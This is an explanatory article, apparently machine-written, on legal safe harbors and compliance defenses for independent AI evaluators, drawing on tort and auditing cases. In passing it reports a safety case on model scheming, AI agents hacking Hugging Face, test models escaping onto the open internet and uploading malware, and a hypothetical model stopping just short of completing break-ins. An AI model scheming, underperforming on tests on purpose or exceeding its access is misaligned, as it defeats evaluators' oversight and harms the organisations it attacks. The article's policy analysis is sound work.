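# Safe harbors for AI evaluators who follow published testing standards

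## What a safe harbor for AI evaluators would protect against

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. AI evaluators are people and organizations, independent of an AI developer, that test its models or assess its safety measures. For them, the main condition would be following a published protocol, a written testing procedure issued or recognized by a government, standards body or professional group. An evaluator that met this condition would have some protection in court if a model later proved more dangerous than the evaluator's report had indicated. Several recent US bills contain versions of this idea.

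### What a negative result means

Much of an evaluator's work is dangerous capability evaluations. The evaluator picks an ability that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, gives the model tasks that require it, and records how far the model gets. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy to the list of abilities worth testing.

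Developers often base their precautions on test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which crossing a capability threshold triggers safeguards and a further assessment of the remaining risk. External evaluators can help confirm that the developer's own tests measure what they should. If their tests and the developer's both miss the capability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards.

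A model does not show all its abilities at the first request, so evaluators use elicitation, the work of getting it to show the most it can do. They can rewrite the prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, allow more computing time and more attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. This work takes money and staff time and has no natural stopping point. A negative result, meaning that the team did not find an ability, therefore depends on the team's methods and budget as much as on the model.

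*The Singapore Consensus* holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of how little a good negative result can support. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not yet scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) gave moderate support to the narrow claim that current models do not reliably display the specific behaviors tested. How far this result applied to real use remained one of the main points in dispute.

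Suppose one model in ten has a certain dangerous ability. When the ability is present, a careful evaluator finds it 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, and neither ever reports it falsely. A clean report from the careful evaluator lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 10% to about 2%. A clean report from the careless one lowers it only to about 6%, even if the two reports are worded identically. In practice, nobody knows the detection rates, because measuring them would require models whose abilities were already known.

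### Why outcomes seldom reveal a careless test

AI evaluation mostly lacks ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. A hospital, by contrast, can check a radiologist's readings against later biopsies. When an evaluator reports that a model lacks an ability and no incident follows, the report may be correct, or the model may have the ability but not have used it.

Serious harms are rare, so usually none follows an evaluation, whether the evaluator was good or bad. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose one in twenty missed capabilities leads to visible harm. Over 100 evaluations of different models, the careful evaluator has about a 90% chance of having no visible harm on their record. The careless one, who misses three times as many dangerous capabilities, still has about a 74% chance. A client comparing their records usually couldn't tell which evaluator was more careful.

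Harm can be hard to trace to a model. Rumman Chowdhury pointed out in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it difficult to identify their bad effects precisely or the mechanisms behind them.

A later discovery of the ability is better evidence, but it proves only that the first evaluator missed something, not that they were careless. The second team may have used a technique that did not exist at the time of the first test. The conditions may also have changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once it has more powerful tools or different users. For chemical and biological risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear even whether evaluations under- or overestimate the danger, partly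 because they tend to test single tools and not a whole workflow.

A court would therefore have to judge the work by examining the prompts, the logs, the hours spent, and what other competent evaluators were doing at the time. A published protocol is attractive mainly because a court can determine whether an evaluator followed it.

### Who might sue, and what they would have to prove

The developer that hired the evaluator could sue over shoddy work under their contract, though the contract may limit what the developer can recover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk that a company might also sue over good-faith findings that caused a backlash against its products or a fall in its share price. A rule about missed capabilities might not cover that suit, which would allege a false alarm.

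People harmed by the model have no contract with the evaluator, so they would have to sue for negligence. Negligence law generally governs claims about services, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Plaintiffs would need to prove that the evaluator owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

Duty means that the evaluator owed reasonable care to the people suing it. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, a company owes a general duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. An evaluator would reply that the developer's activities, not its own, created the risk. But American courts sometimes impose a duty on those who take on safety work for someone else when outsiders depend on that work. How this would apply to an AI evaluation is an open question.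 *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asks whether auditors should answer for faulty audits "also as public fiduciaries", with obligations beyond those to their clients.

Breach means that the evaluator fell below the standard of care, the level of care that the court requires. Because there is no ground truth, the injured person cannot prove breach by the missed capability alone, and an otherwise clean record does not show that the evaluator was careful.

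A poor test caused harm only if, at a minimum, a better test would probably have found the ability and the developer would probably have acted on the finding. The developer might well have released the model anyway, in which case the poor test made no difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that other priorities may override accurate results.

Loss is a simple question when someone is injured or property is damaged, and a harder one when the harm is only financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend the duty of care to some losses of this second kind when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

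Investors in the developer would mainly lose money, and their position resembles that of shareholders who sue accounting firms. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports a $34 million settlement by Deloitte and an arbitration award of about $9 million against BDO, which BDO is appealing. Few investors bring such cases, however, and judges dismiss most of them early, though plaintiffs do better if they can show that the auditor ignored clear warning signs.

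All this is still largely hypothetical for AI. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against an AI evaluator over the quality of its testing appears to have become public. The prominent suits of 2026 have been against developers. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cover two suits against OpenAI, filed after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nearest parallel is one suit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI. That suit also names Delve Technologies, which had certified another company's compliance with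 industry standards.

One evaluator, Irregular, which tests how well models can hack, does have an obvious exposure of another kind. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, recounts how errors in Irregular's test setup left models from several developers connected to the open internet, where they compromised real organizations. In one case, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular traced the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. Neither Irregular nor the three developers that Martin asked would say whether any victim was considering legal action. If a victim did sue, a safe harbor for missed capabilities would not help, because the claim would be about harm that the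 test itself caused.

### How strong the protection could be

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests a new model in January for the ability to break into hospital networks. The evaluator follows a published protocol exactly, using the listed tasks and tools and the set number of attempts. The model fails, the evaluator reports that the model lacks the ability, and the developer releases it without special safeguards. In July a second team gives the model a form of further training that the protocol does not mention, and it easily breaks into a test network. Criminals copy the method and shut down a real hospital's systems, harming patients. The hospital sues the evaluator. Experts disagree about whether a careful evaluator would have tried that training in January.

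How much the January protocol helps the evaluator depends on the legal form of the protection. There are four main options, which vary in strength.

| Form of protection | What following the protocol does | What the hospital can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury may weigh it with everything else | Argue that a careful evaluator would have gone further |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the evaluator took reasonable care | Overturn it with evidence, such as messages showing that staff knew of a stronger method and skipped it |
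| Complete defense | The evaluator wins once it proves that it followed the protocol | Dispute that it did |
| Immunity | The law bars the lawsuit itself | Show that a narrow exception applies, such as fraud |

The weakest form of safe harbor may not require a new statute. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, notes that defendants in negligence cases may offer compliance with professional standards as proof that they acted reasonably. It also warns that plaintiffs can cite a company's own policies and public statements as evidence of the care it owed. If an evaluator's website promised the best elicitation available, plaintiffs in the hospital case could cite that promise even if the evaluator had followed the protocol.

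The choice between a presumption and a complete defense mainly affects the quality of testing. An evaluator's knowledge of a better method is still relevant under a presumption, but under a complete defense it matters only if the protocol itself required that method. A complete defense and immunity differ largely in cost. A court may not rule on a defense until after document requests, expert witnesses and perhaps a trial, which might bankrupt a small testing organization even if it won. Immunity can end the case near the start.

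### Other protections with the same name

Discussions of AI policy use "safe harbor" for at least two other things, and arguments for one often turn up in support of another.

Some proposals would protect the developer by limiting what victims can recover from a company that submits its model to outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues are wary of these protections and warn that granting a broad one in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. In the hospital case, such a rule would help the developer but not the evaluator. If both were protected, the hospital might be able to sue only the criminals.

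Other proposals would protect outside researchers from the developer. Many companies' terms of service forbid probing that safety research requires, so researchers who do it risk an account ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, asked companies to commit voluntarily not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend the accounts of those who do it (a technical one). Both protections would depend on researchers disclosing any flaws responsibly. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection of this kind, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks to researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) endorses the idea and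 specifies in a footnote that it means protection for third-party researchers.

A rule like this protects people from being punished for testing. It doesn't address how well they tested, so the hospital could still sue a researcher whose account was safe from suspension. The distinction is not always clear, however. Brundage and colleagues recommend a single set of safe harbors for research and auditing that covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, provided that evaluators follow established best practices.

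### The case for and against

Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less capital than developers, while the AI market is so large that a single claim could dwarf an auditor's fee. A rational auditor might therefore turn down the highest-risk systems, which most need independent testing, even before anyone has sued. The Future Society, a nonprofit whose comments NTIA quotes, objected that absolute liability for auditors would wrongly presuppose that they can audit for novel risks. If one team misses a problem in January and a second team finds it easily in July, a jury that has just heard about the second test may find it hard to picture what was reasonable at the time of the first. A protocol fixed in advance gives evaluators a standard to rely on and insurers a basis for setting premiums.

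Opponents can reply that negligence law already asks only for reasonable care, and that the plaintiff's burden of proof is heavy. There are no known suits over missed capabilities, so the protection might address a danger that hardly exists. It could also deprive someone injured after a bad test of the only defendant at fault, which is why Brundage and colleagues insist that a safe harbor must not leave a gap where neither developer nor auditor is liable. The Future Society favored sharing liability among developers, deployers and auditors because it encourages all of them to be diligent. A safe harbor could weaken that pressure and encourage evaluators to do only what the protocol requires. The protocol may also be a poor guide. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that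 reliably measure what assessors want them to, so an evaluator could fully follow a recognized procedure and still learn little about what the model can do.

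## How the compliance defense works

A compliance defense is the argument that a defendant is not liable because it followed the applicable rule or standard. American courts developed it mostly in cases about railroad crossings, medicines and consumer products. To apply it, a court asks which standard counts, whether that standard addressed the risk that led to the harm, whether the defendant complied, and how much weight to give compliance. Evaluators who want a safe harbor are mostly asking for a stronger version of this defense than courts normally allow.

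### Which standard counts

A standard may come from a legislature, a regulator, a professional body or the customs of a trade, which carry the least authority. The classic case on trade custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds the evening before, but neither tug received it because the only radios aboard belonged to the captains and did not work. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast that morning.

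The tug owner's best argument was that the business had not generally adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices and can never set its own test of reasonable care. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so the tugs should have had one. The case is a slightly weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Hand also found no settled custom. One company equipped its tugs with radios, and the rest left the decision to their crews. The principle still poses a problem for a young field such as AI evaluation. If every testing company gave a model ten attempts at each task when a thousand would cost little more, their shared practice would not protect them.

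A written standard from outside the trade offers a stronger defense, but the edition matters. The New Mexico Supreme Court heard a case about apartment balconies built in 1982, when the building code allowed gaps of up to nine inches between guardrail posts. The gaps on these balconies were just under that limit. Later editions of the code followed, and the plaintiff asked the trial judge to instruct the jury that the landlord had broken the law. The judge refused, and the jury found that the landlord had not been negligent.

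### Whether the standard addressed the risk

A federal statute in 1928 required some ships to carry radio transmitters. Hand set it aside because the transmitters were for calling for help, not getting news. A rule's purpose must also match the accident when a plaintiff relies on a broken rule. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), part of an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, breaking a statute without excuse is negligence if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it protects.

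Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, explains the reasoning with the usual formula for reasonable care, which requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L), or B < PL. If a product poses two risks, PL₁ and PL₂, a regulator who considers only the first may conclude that B₁ < PL₁ and require a precaution costing B₁. A court can accept that conclusion and still find that the manufacturer should have spent a larger sum, B₂, because B₂ < PL₁ + PL₂. The regulation is a floor because the regulator considered only one of the two risks.

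A testing protocol can have the same gap. For example, a protocol may do a good job of measuring whether a model gives useful hacking advice to a novice, but it would be little help to an evaluator after a model broke into a network on its own.

### Whether the defendant complied

Compliance is an affirmative defense, so the defendant has to prove it. This is easy when the requirement is a physical dimension that anyone can measure. An evaluator with complete logs could show just as easily that it ran the listed tasks the required number of times.

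Professional standards usually require judgment as well as listed steps, so a defendant can complete every step and still fall short. In 2017 a federal judge in Alabama found the accounting firm PwC negligent in its audits of Colonial Bank, which had lost heavily to a fraud involving a mortgage company. Auditing standards required PwC to plan its work to detect serious fraud, and the judge found it had not. A protocol that required evaluators to use "adequate elicitation" would be open to the same kind of dispute.

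An evaluator that narrowly fails to comply with a protocol might get partial protection. The *Restatement* excuses people who break a statute despite taking reasonable care to comply with it. A similar rule for protocols would help an evaluator that ran 90 of 100 required attempts before a server failed. But the excuse would only stop the plaintiff from treating the violation as negligence in itself. It would not give the evaluator the benefit of having complied.

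### How much compliance is worth

In most American courts, compliance is relevant but not conclusive, and California's AI legislation has used the same formula. Section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from 1965, allows a jury to find negligence despite compliance with a statute or regulation if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, from 1998, applies much the same rule to defective products. Geistfeld traces the rule to an 1892 Supreme Court case about a railroad crossing, in which the Court held that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could fix in advance what care every crossing would need.

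Breaking a safety rule usually proves negligence, but obeying one is only some evidence of care. A 1991 American Law Institute study favored giving compliance more weight, on the grounds that regulators have more expertise than juries and can consider more than the case at hand. Other critics have complained that courts dismiss the defense almost automatically.

Geistfeld defends the courts for presuming that a regulation sets only a minimum standard. He argues that they do so because regulators can rarely examine every risk and every precaution. Even the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees about a quarter of American consumer spending, could not meet its responsibilities in 2007, according to its own science subcommittee. A defendant can overturn the presumption by proving that the regulator considered the full range of risks and chose the best level of safety. Geistfeld argues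 that compliance should then be a complete defense, unless the technology, the costs or the known risks have since changed.

A change in cost alone can make a standard outdated. Suppose a standards body considers requiring evaluators to give each model extra training before testing it. The training costs $2 million per model and would prevent an expected $1 million of harm, so the body reasonably leaves it out. A year later, the price has fallen to $200,000. The protocol still omits the training, but a careful evaluator would now do it, and a court would have no reason to defer to the old decision.

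The official comment to section 4 is more cautious than Geistfeld. Under it, a court may treat compliance as decisive when the rule is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and came from a thorough, fair and expert process. A new AI testing protocol could easily meet the first condition. The last would be harder to meet, given how little anyone knows about which tests work. Both *Restatement* rules also concern statutes and government regulations. Unless a statute raised its status, an industry group's protocol would probably count only as evidence of custom, which is not decisive, as the tugboat case showed.

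States can give compliance more or less weight. Colorado presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with an applicable government safety rule, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) excluded evidence of compliance with industry and government standards from strict product liability cases. Strict liability depends on the condition of the product, but an evaluator would normally face a negligence claim, in which the main issue is its conduct. So even in Pennsylvania, an evaluator could expect a jury to hear that it followed the protocol.

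### Approval that bars the lawsuit

Manufacturers often prefer to argue preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the state law under which most injured people sue. A court has some discretion over a compliance defense, but it must follow a federal statute that preempts the claim.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for medical devices. A federal statute forbids states to impose device requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the design or label would be such a requirement, so the statute barred the suit. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

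The depth of the FDA's review mattered. The agency spent an average of about 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that reached the market by an easier route, in which the agency spent about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device was equivalent to an older one.

Drug makers get less protection than device makers, although the FDA reviews drugs closely too. Diana Levine, a musician, lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the injection method the clinic used. The FDA had approved the label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let her verdict stand. Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened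 the warning without waiting for FDA permission. To block the lawsuit, Wyeth would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. Similarly, if a protocol allows an evaluator to run further tests, following the protocol is a poor excuse for not running them.

A 1995 Michigan statute went further than federal law. It protected a drug company from liability for an FDA-approved drug if the drug and its label complied with the approval, unless the company had bribed officials or withheld information that would have changed the agency's decision. The fraud exception became very hard to use after a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that plaintiffs could not invoke it unless the FDA itself had found the fraud. The court reasoned that policing fraud on a federal agency was a federal matter. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split evenly, leaving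 the conflict unresolved. The immunity even defeated the state's attempt to recover its spending on the painkiller Vioxx. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023. An immunity for evaluators with a fraud exception would raise a similar problem, because someone would have to prove the fraud and the best evidence would be in the evaluator's files.

### Auditors and their professional standards

Evaluators inspect other companies' products, so financial auditors are a closer model than drug manufacturers. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), the Second Circuit upheld the criminal convictions of three accountants who had audited Continental Vending. The company's president had been borrowing its money through an affiliated firm to pay for his stock trading. A footnote in the accounts disclosed the loan to the affiliate, but did not reveal that the money had gone on to the president or that much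 of the collateral was Continental's own stock.

Eight expert accountants testified that the footnote was consistent with professional standards. The defense wanted the judge to tell the jury that compliance with those standards ruled out a conviction. He refused and told the jurors to ask whether the accounts as a whole were fair. Compliance could be very persuasive evidence of good faith, but it was not conclusive. The appeals court agreed. An auditor can normally assume that managers are honest, but not after finding reason to think that they are looting the company.

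*Simon* involved knowing deception, and courts have been more lenient with auditors in civil cases where none was proved. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western states, required the accounting firm Arthur Young only to comply in good faith with generally accepted auditing standards. It took the same approach in *Monroe v. Hughes* (1994), holding that good-faith compliance satisfied an auditor's duty of reasonable care. This is close to the complete defense that some evaluators want. But it depends on detailed standards that the auditing profession has developed over decades, and those standards require auditors to investigate when something looks wrong.

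### The breast implant cases

The most instructive litigation about following a prescribed inspection procedure comes from Europe. Under the EU rules of the time, a manufacturer could not sell breast implants until a notified body, an organization designated by a national government, had assessed them. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body for the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and design file and inspected the company periodically. It did not test the implants, and the procedure did not generally require it to.

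From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with a silicone gel that its approved design did not allow. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that PIP sold nearly a million defective implants, and that its certifier, TÜV, inspected its premises 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without finding any breach. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, which left TÜV as the obvious defendant.

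A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, and the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the procedure required. According to *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017), the Court ruled in February 2017 (case C-219/15) that a notified body has no general duty of surveillance and doesn't ordinarily have to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But when there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The Court left it to national law to determine when a notified body that fails to do so owes patients compensation.

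Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for TÜV that June. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favor, the last of which became final in 2023. It also reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain rejected claims. The company says that PIP hid all evidence of the other gel and that a private certifier could not have detected the fraud.

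French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. According to an official reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV in 2013 to pay each claimant 3,000 euros. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, finding that the company had "fulfilled its obligations", as quoted in DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015). In 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set that judgment aside. It held that the appeals judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

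In a related case in February 2021, the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix ruled against TÜV, and the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the appeal court's finding of fault. TÜV had relied on international auditing standards, which called for periodic audits and sampling unless the auditor knew of signs of trouble. TÜV also argued that matching gel purchases to production would have required reconciling stocks, orders and product lines, a complicated task that made sense only if someone already suspected fraud.

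The argument failed on the facts. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and PIP had not falsified its records of approved gel. Those records showed no purchases in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. The judges saw this as an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

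The French and German courts applied the same EU rule and differed mainly over whether there had been a sign that TÜV should have noticed. The French reasoning seems stronger, at least for the period after 2004, though it benefits from hindsight. Someone looking for a gel fraud would check the gel purchases first, but an auditor in 2004 had many raw materials to check.

The timing also limited the damages. The Cour de cassation set aside the Aix ruling on compensation because the appeals judges had blamed TÜV for certified implants from April 2001 onward, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the anomaly should have been discovered at an audit in November 2004. It sent the remaining questions to an appeals court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says the Lyon court's judgments could also be appealed.

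Some women had already won larger sums. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes awards to 13 women averaging 16,555 euros. The French high court has since kept to its position. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites rulings from January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the facts called for.

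### The defense in the hospital case

In the hypothetical hospital case, the January protocol addressed the risk that materialized, and the evaluator followed it exactly. The first three steps therefore favor the evaluator. Under the ordinary American rule, the evaluator would still have to face a jury because the experts disagree about the extra training. If nobody could have known of the technique in January, the evaluator could separately raise the state-of-the-art defense. If the technique was known and cheap, the protocol's omission of it would be a weak excuse.

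Now suppose the January transcripts show the model completing every stage of the break-in except the last, and then stopping without explanation in run after run. The protocol counts only completed break-ins, so the evaluator records a failure each time. These transcripts are the equivalent of PIP's purchasing records. On the French reasoning, the evaluator had a warning in its own files and should have investigated, even though no step in the protocol told it to. *Simon* supports the same conclusion, although the accountants in that case knew much more about the wrongdoing.

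Other parts of the law transfer poorly, because product rules apply to objects and an evaluator sells a professional opinion. A landlord who follows the building code installs a railing of a certain width, which anyone can measure years later. An evaluator who follows a protocol does not make the model safer, but gives the client a conclusion about what the model can do, including under conditions that nobody tested. The California Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), where it described an audit report as a professional opinion that outsiders cannot easily check against a fixed measure. It used this reasoning to protect auditors from most negligence claims by investors and lenders who were not their clients. The losses there were financial, however, and the court might have less sympathy for an evaluator if patients had been injured.

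An opinion's wording can also overstate the results. The evaluator in the hospital case reported that the model lacked the ability, although the tests showed only that it had failed the protocol's tasks. Following the protocol is a good defense against a charge of careless testing, but not against a charge that the report claimed too much. A safe harbor would need to cover the two charges separately, perhaps by protecting only reports that state what the evaluator did not try.

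The strongest protections for manufacturers also depended on official review of the particular product. In Riegel v. Medtronic, FDA staff had examined the catheter before Medtronic could sell it. Under most safe harbor proposals, a government or professional body would approve the testing procedure in advance, but no official would check whether the procedure suited the particular AI model before the evaluator used it.

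## How the state-of-the-art defense works

A state-of-the-art defense is the argument that a defendant is not liable because nobody could have known or done better at the time. Manufacturers raise it when a product's danger is discovered only after they have sold it. The evaluator in the hospital case could make the same argument if nobody had invented the extra training by January. A court has to work out what people knew, or could do, on a particular date, without the written standard it starts from when judging compliance.

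### Three meanings of the phrase

Courts and lawyers use "state of the art" in three senses. It can mean customary practice, which is what most of an industry does. It can mean the best feasible practice, which is the safest design or method a company could realistically have used, whether or not its competitors did. Or it can mean the limit of knowledge, which is the most that any researcher could have discovered about the danger.

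New Jersey's statute on defective designs defines the state of the art by what was feasible. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction, quotes the rule that a manufacturer is not liable if no practical and technically feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. According to a companion instruction, proving that no such alternative existed ends the case. If one was feasible, the jury must still decide whether it was reasonable to expect it.

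The meaning of "state of the art" can decide a case. Suppose a paper published in November described the extra training from the hospital case, and by January two of twenty evaluators were using it. The training cost $50,000 per model and required access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The evaluator in the hospital case skipped it. If the term means custom, the evaluator wins, because most of its competitors skipped the training too. If it means the best feasible practice, the result depends on whether the evaluator could have obtained the weights and paid for the work. If it means the limit of knowledge, the evaluator loses, because anyone could have read the paper.

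Industry custom is the weakest basis for a defense, as the tugboat case showed. The hardest to prove is usually that the danger was beyond the limit of knowledge at the time. If the danger was well known but impossible to prevent, a defendant may do better by arguing that prevention wasn't feasible.

### The European version

The EU based its state-of-the-art defense on the limit of scientific and technical knowledge. Its 1985 Product Liability Directive made producers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. Under Article 7(e), a producer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge that existed when the product first went on sale. European lawyers call this the development risk defense.

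Britain's version looked more generous to producers because it depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, since a producer could win by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice dismissed the claim, partly because the Commission could not point to any British court that had read the law that way. The judges also explained that the relevant knowledge under Article 7(e) includes the most advanced in any field, regardless of industry practice. The producer is presumed to have that knowledge, but only if it was accessible at the time.

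The judges left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. *The development risks defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, recounts an example that Advocate General Tesauro had given when advising them. An American university's study in an international English-language journal is accessible, but similar research by an academic in Manchuria is not if it is published in Chinese in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. Hogan Lovells argues that online search and machine translation have made even the Manchurian study easy to find. Picking out the sound results is now the harder task. A search on measles and encephalitis would have produced a few hundred papers in 2000 and now produces tens of thousands. Evaluators face a similar problem, since new elicitation techniques often appear first in preprints and blog posts of very uneven quality.

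In England, producers cannot use the defense for a known danger, even if they cannot tell which products carry it. In the Queen's Bench Division's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the blood services. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, probably 1% to 3% of it in Britain. The blood services argued that they could not tell which donations were infected. According to CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, the judge found this irrelevant because they knew of the risk. Litigation Letter, a legal newsletter, summarizes his reasoning as holding that a producer that knows of a defect and carries on does so at its own risk.

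Other courts have ruled differently on similar facts. The judgment, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, describes a 1995 German case in which a mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler had carried out seven different inspections, but the court rejected its defense. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defense from a blood supplier whose donor had caught HIV too recently for a test to detect it. In the United States, an Illinois court held a hospital strictly liable for blood with undetectable hepatitis, and legislators responded by giving blood banks immunity, as most states did.

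This disagreement would matter a great deal to evaluators, because everyone in the field knows that tests miss abilities. If knowing about that general risk were enough to defeat the defense, no evaluator could use it. The Amsterdam result suggests a more workable question, which is whether anyone could have detected the ability in this particular model.

### The new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a May 2026 correction made the start a day earlier. The directive covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

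Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development risk defense but extends the relevant period for judging what was known. It refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and control includes the ability to supply software updates. The wording leaves some doubt about how the two periods fit together, but a developer that can still update its model will probably have to keep up with discoveries made after release.

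Under Article 18, member states can keep existing laws that deny the defense, or adopt new ones for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies them and they are proportionate. A state could therefore try to deny the defense to developers of certain AI systems. An older study for the European Commission predicted that removing the defense would lead companies to innovate less and would raise insurance costs in some industries.

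Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts and seven had taken early steps. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. National versions of the defense will differ. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany makes an exception for genetic engineering products.

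### Asbestos and gray teeth

American courts have disagreed about whether to allow the defense at all, and New Jersey's highest court gave two different answers within two years.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), asbestos manufacturers were sued by workers exposed to asbestos, some as early as the 1930s, and by the families of workers who had died. They said the products had carried no warnings before the 1960s. The manufacturers replied that until then doctors had thought the danger was limited to textile mills, where the dust was much thicker than in places such as shipyards. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed this was true and still struck out the defense. Strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, so the companies' ignorance made no difference.

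The court also gave practical reasons. Manufacturers can insure against unknown dangers and include the cost in their prices, while an injured worker cannot. The state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so the defense could reward an industry for neglecting that research. A danger counts as knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the tests of the day, even if none did. To prove what was knowable in a given year, each side would need experts in the history of science to speculate, and the court doubted that juries could follow them.

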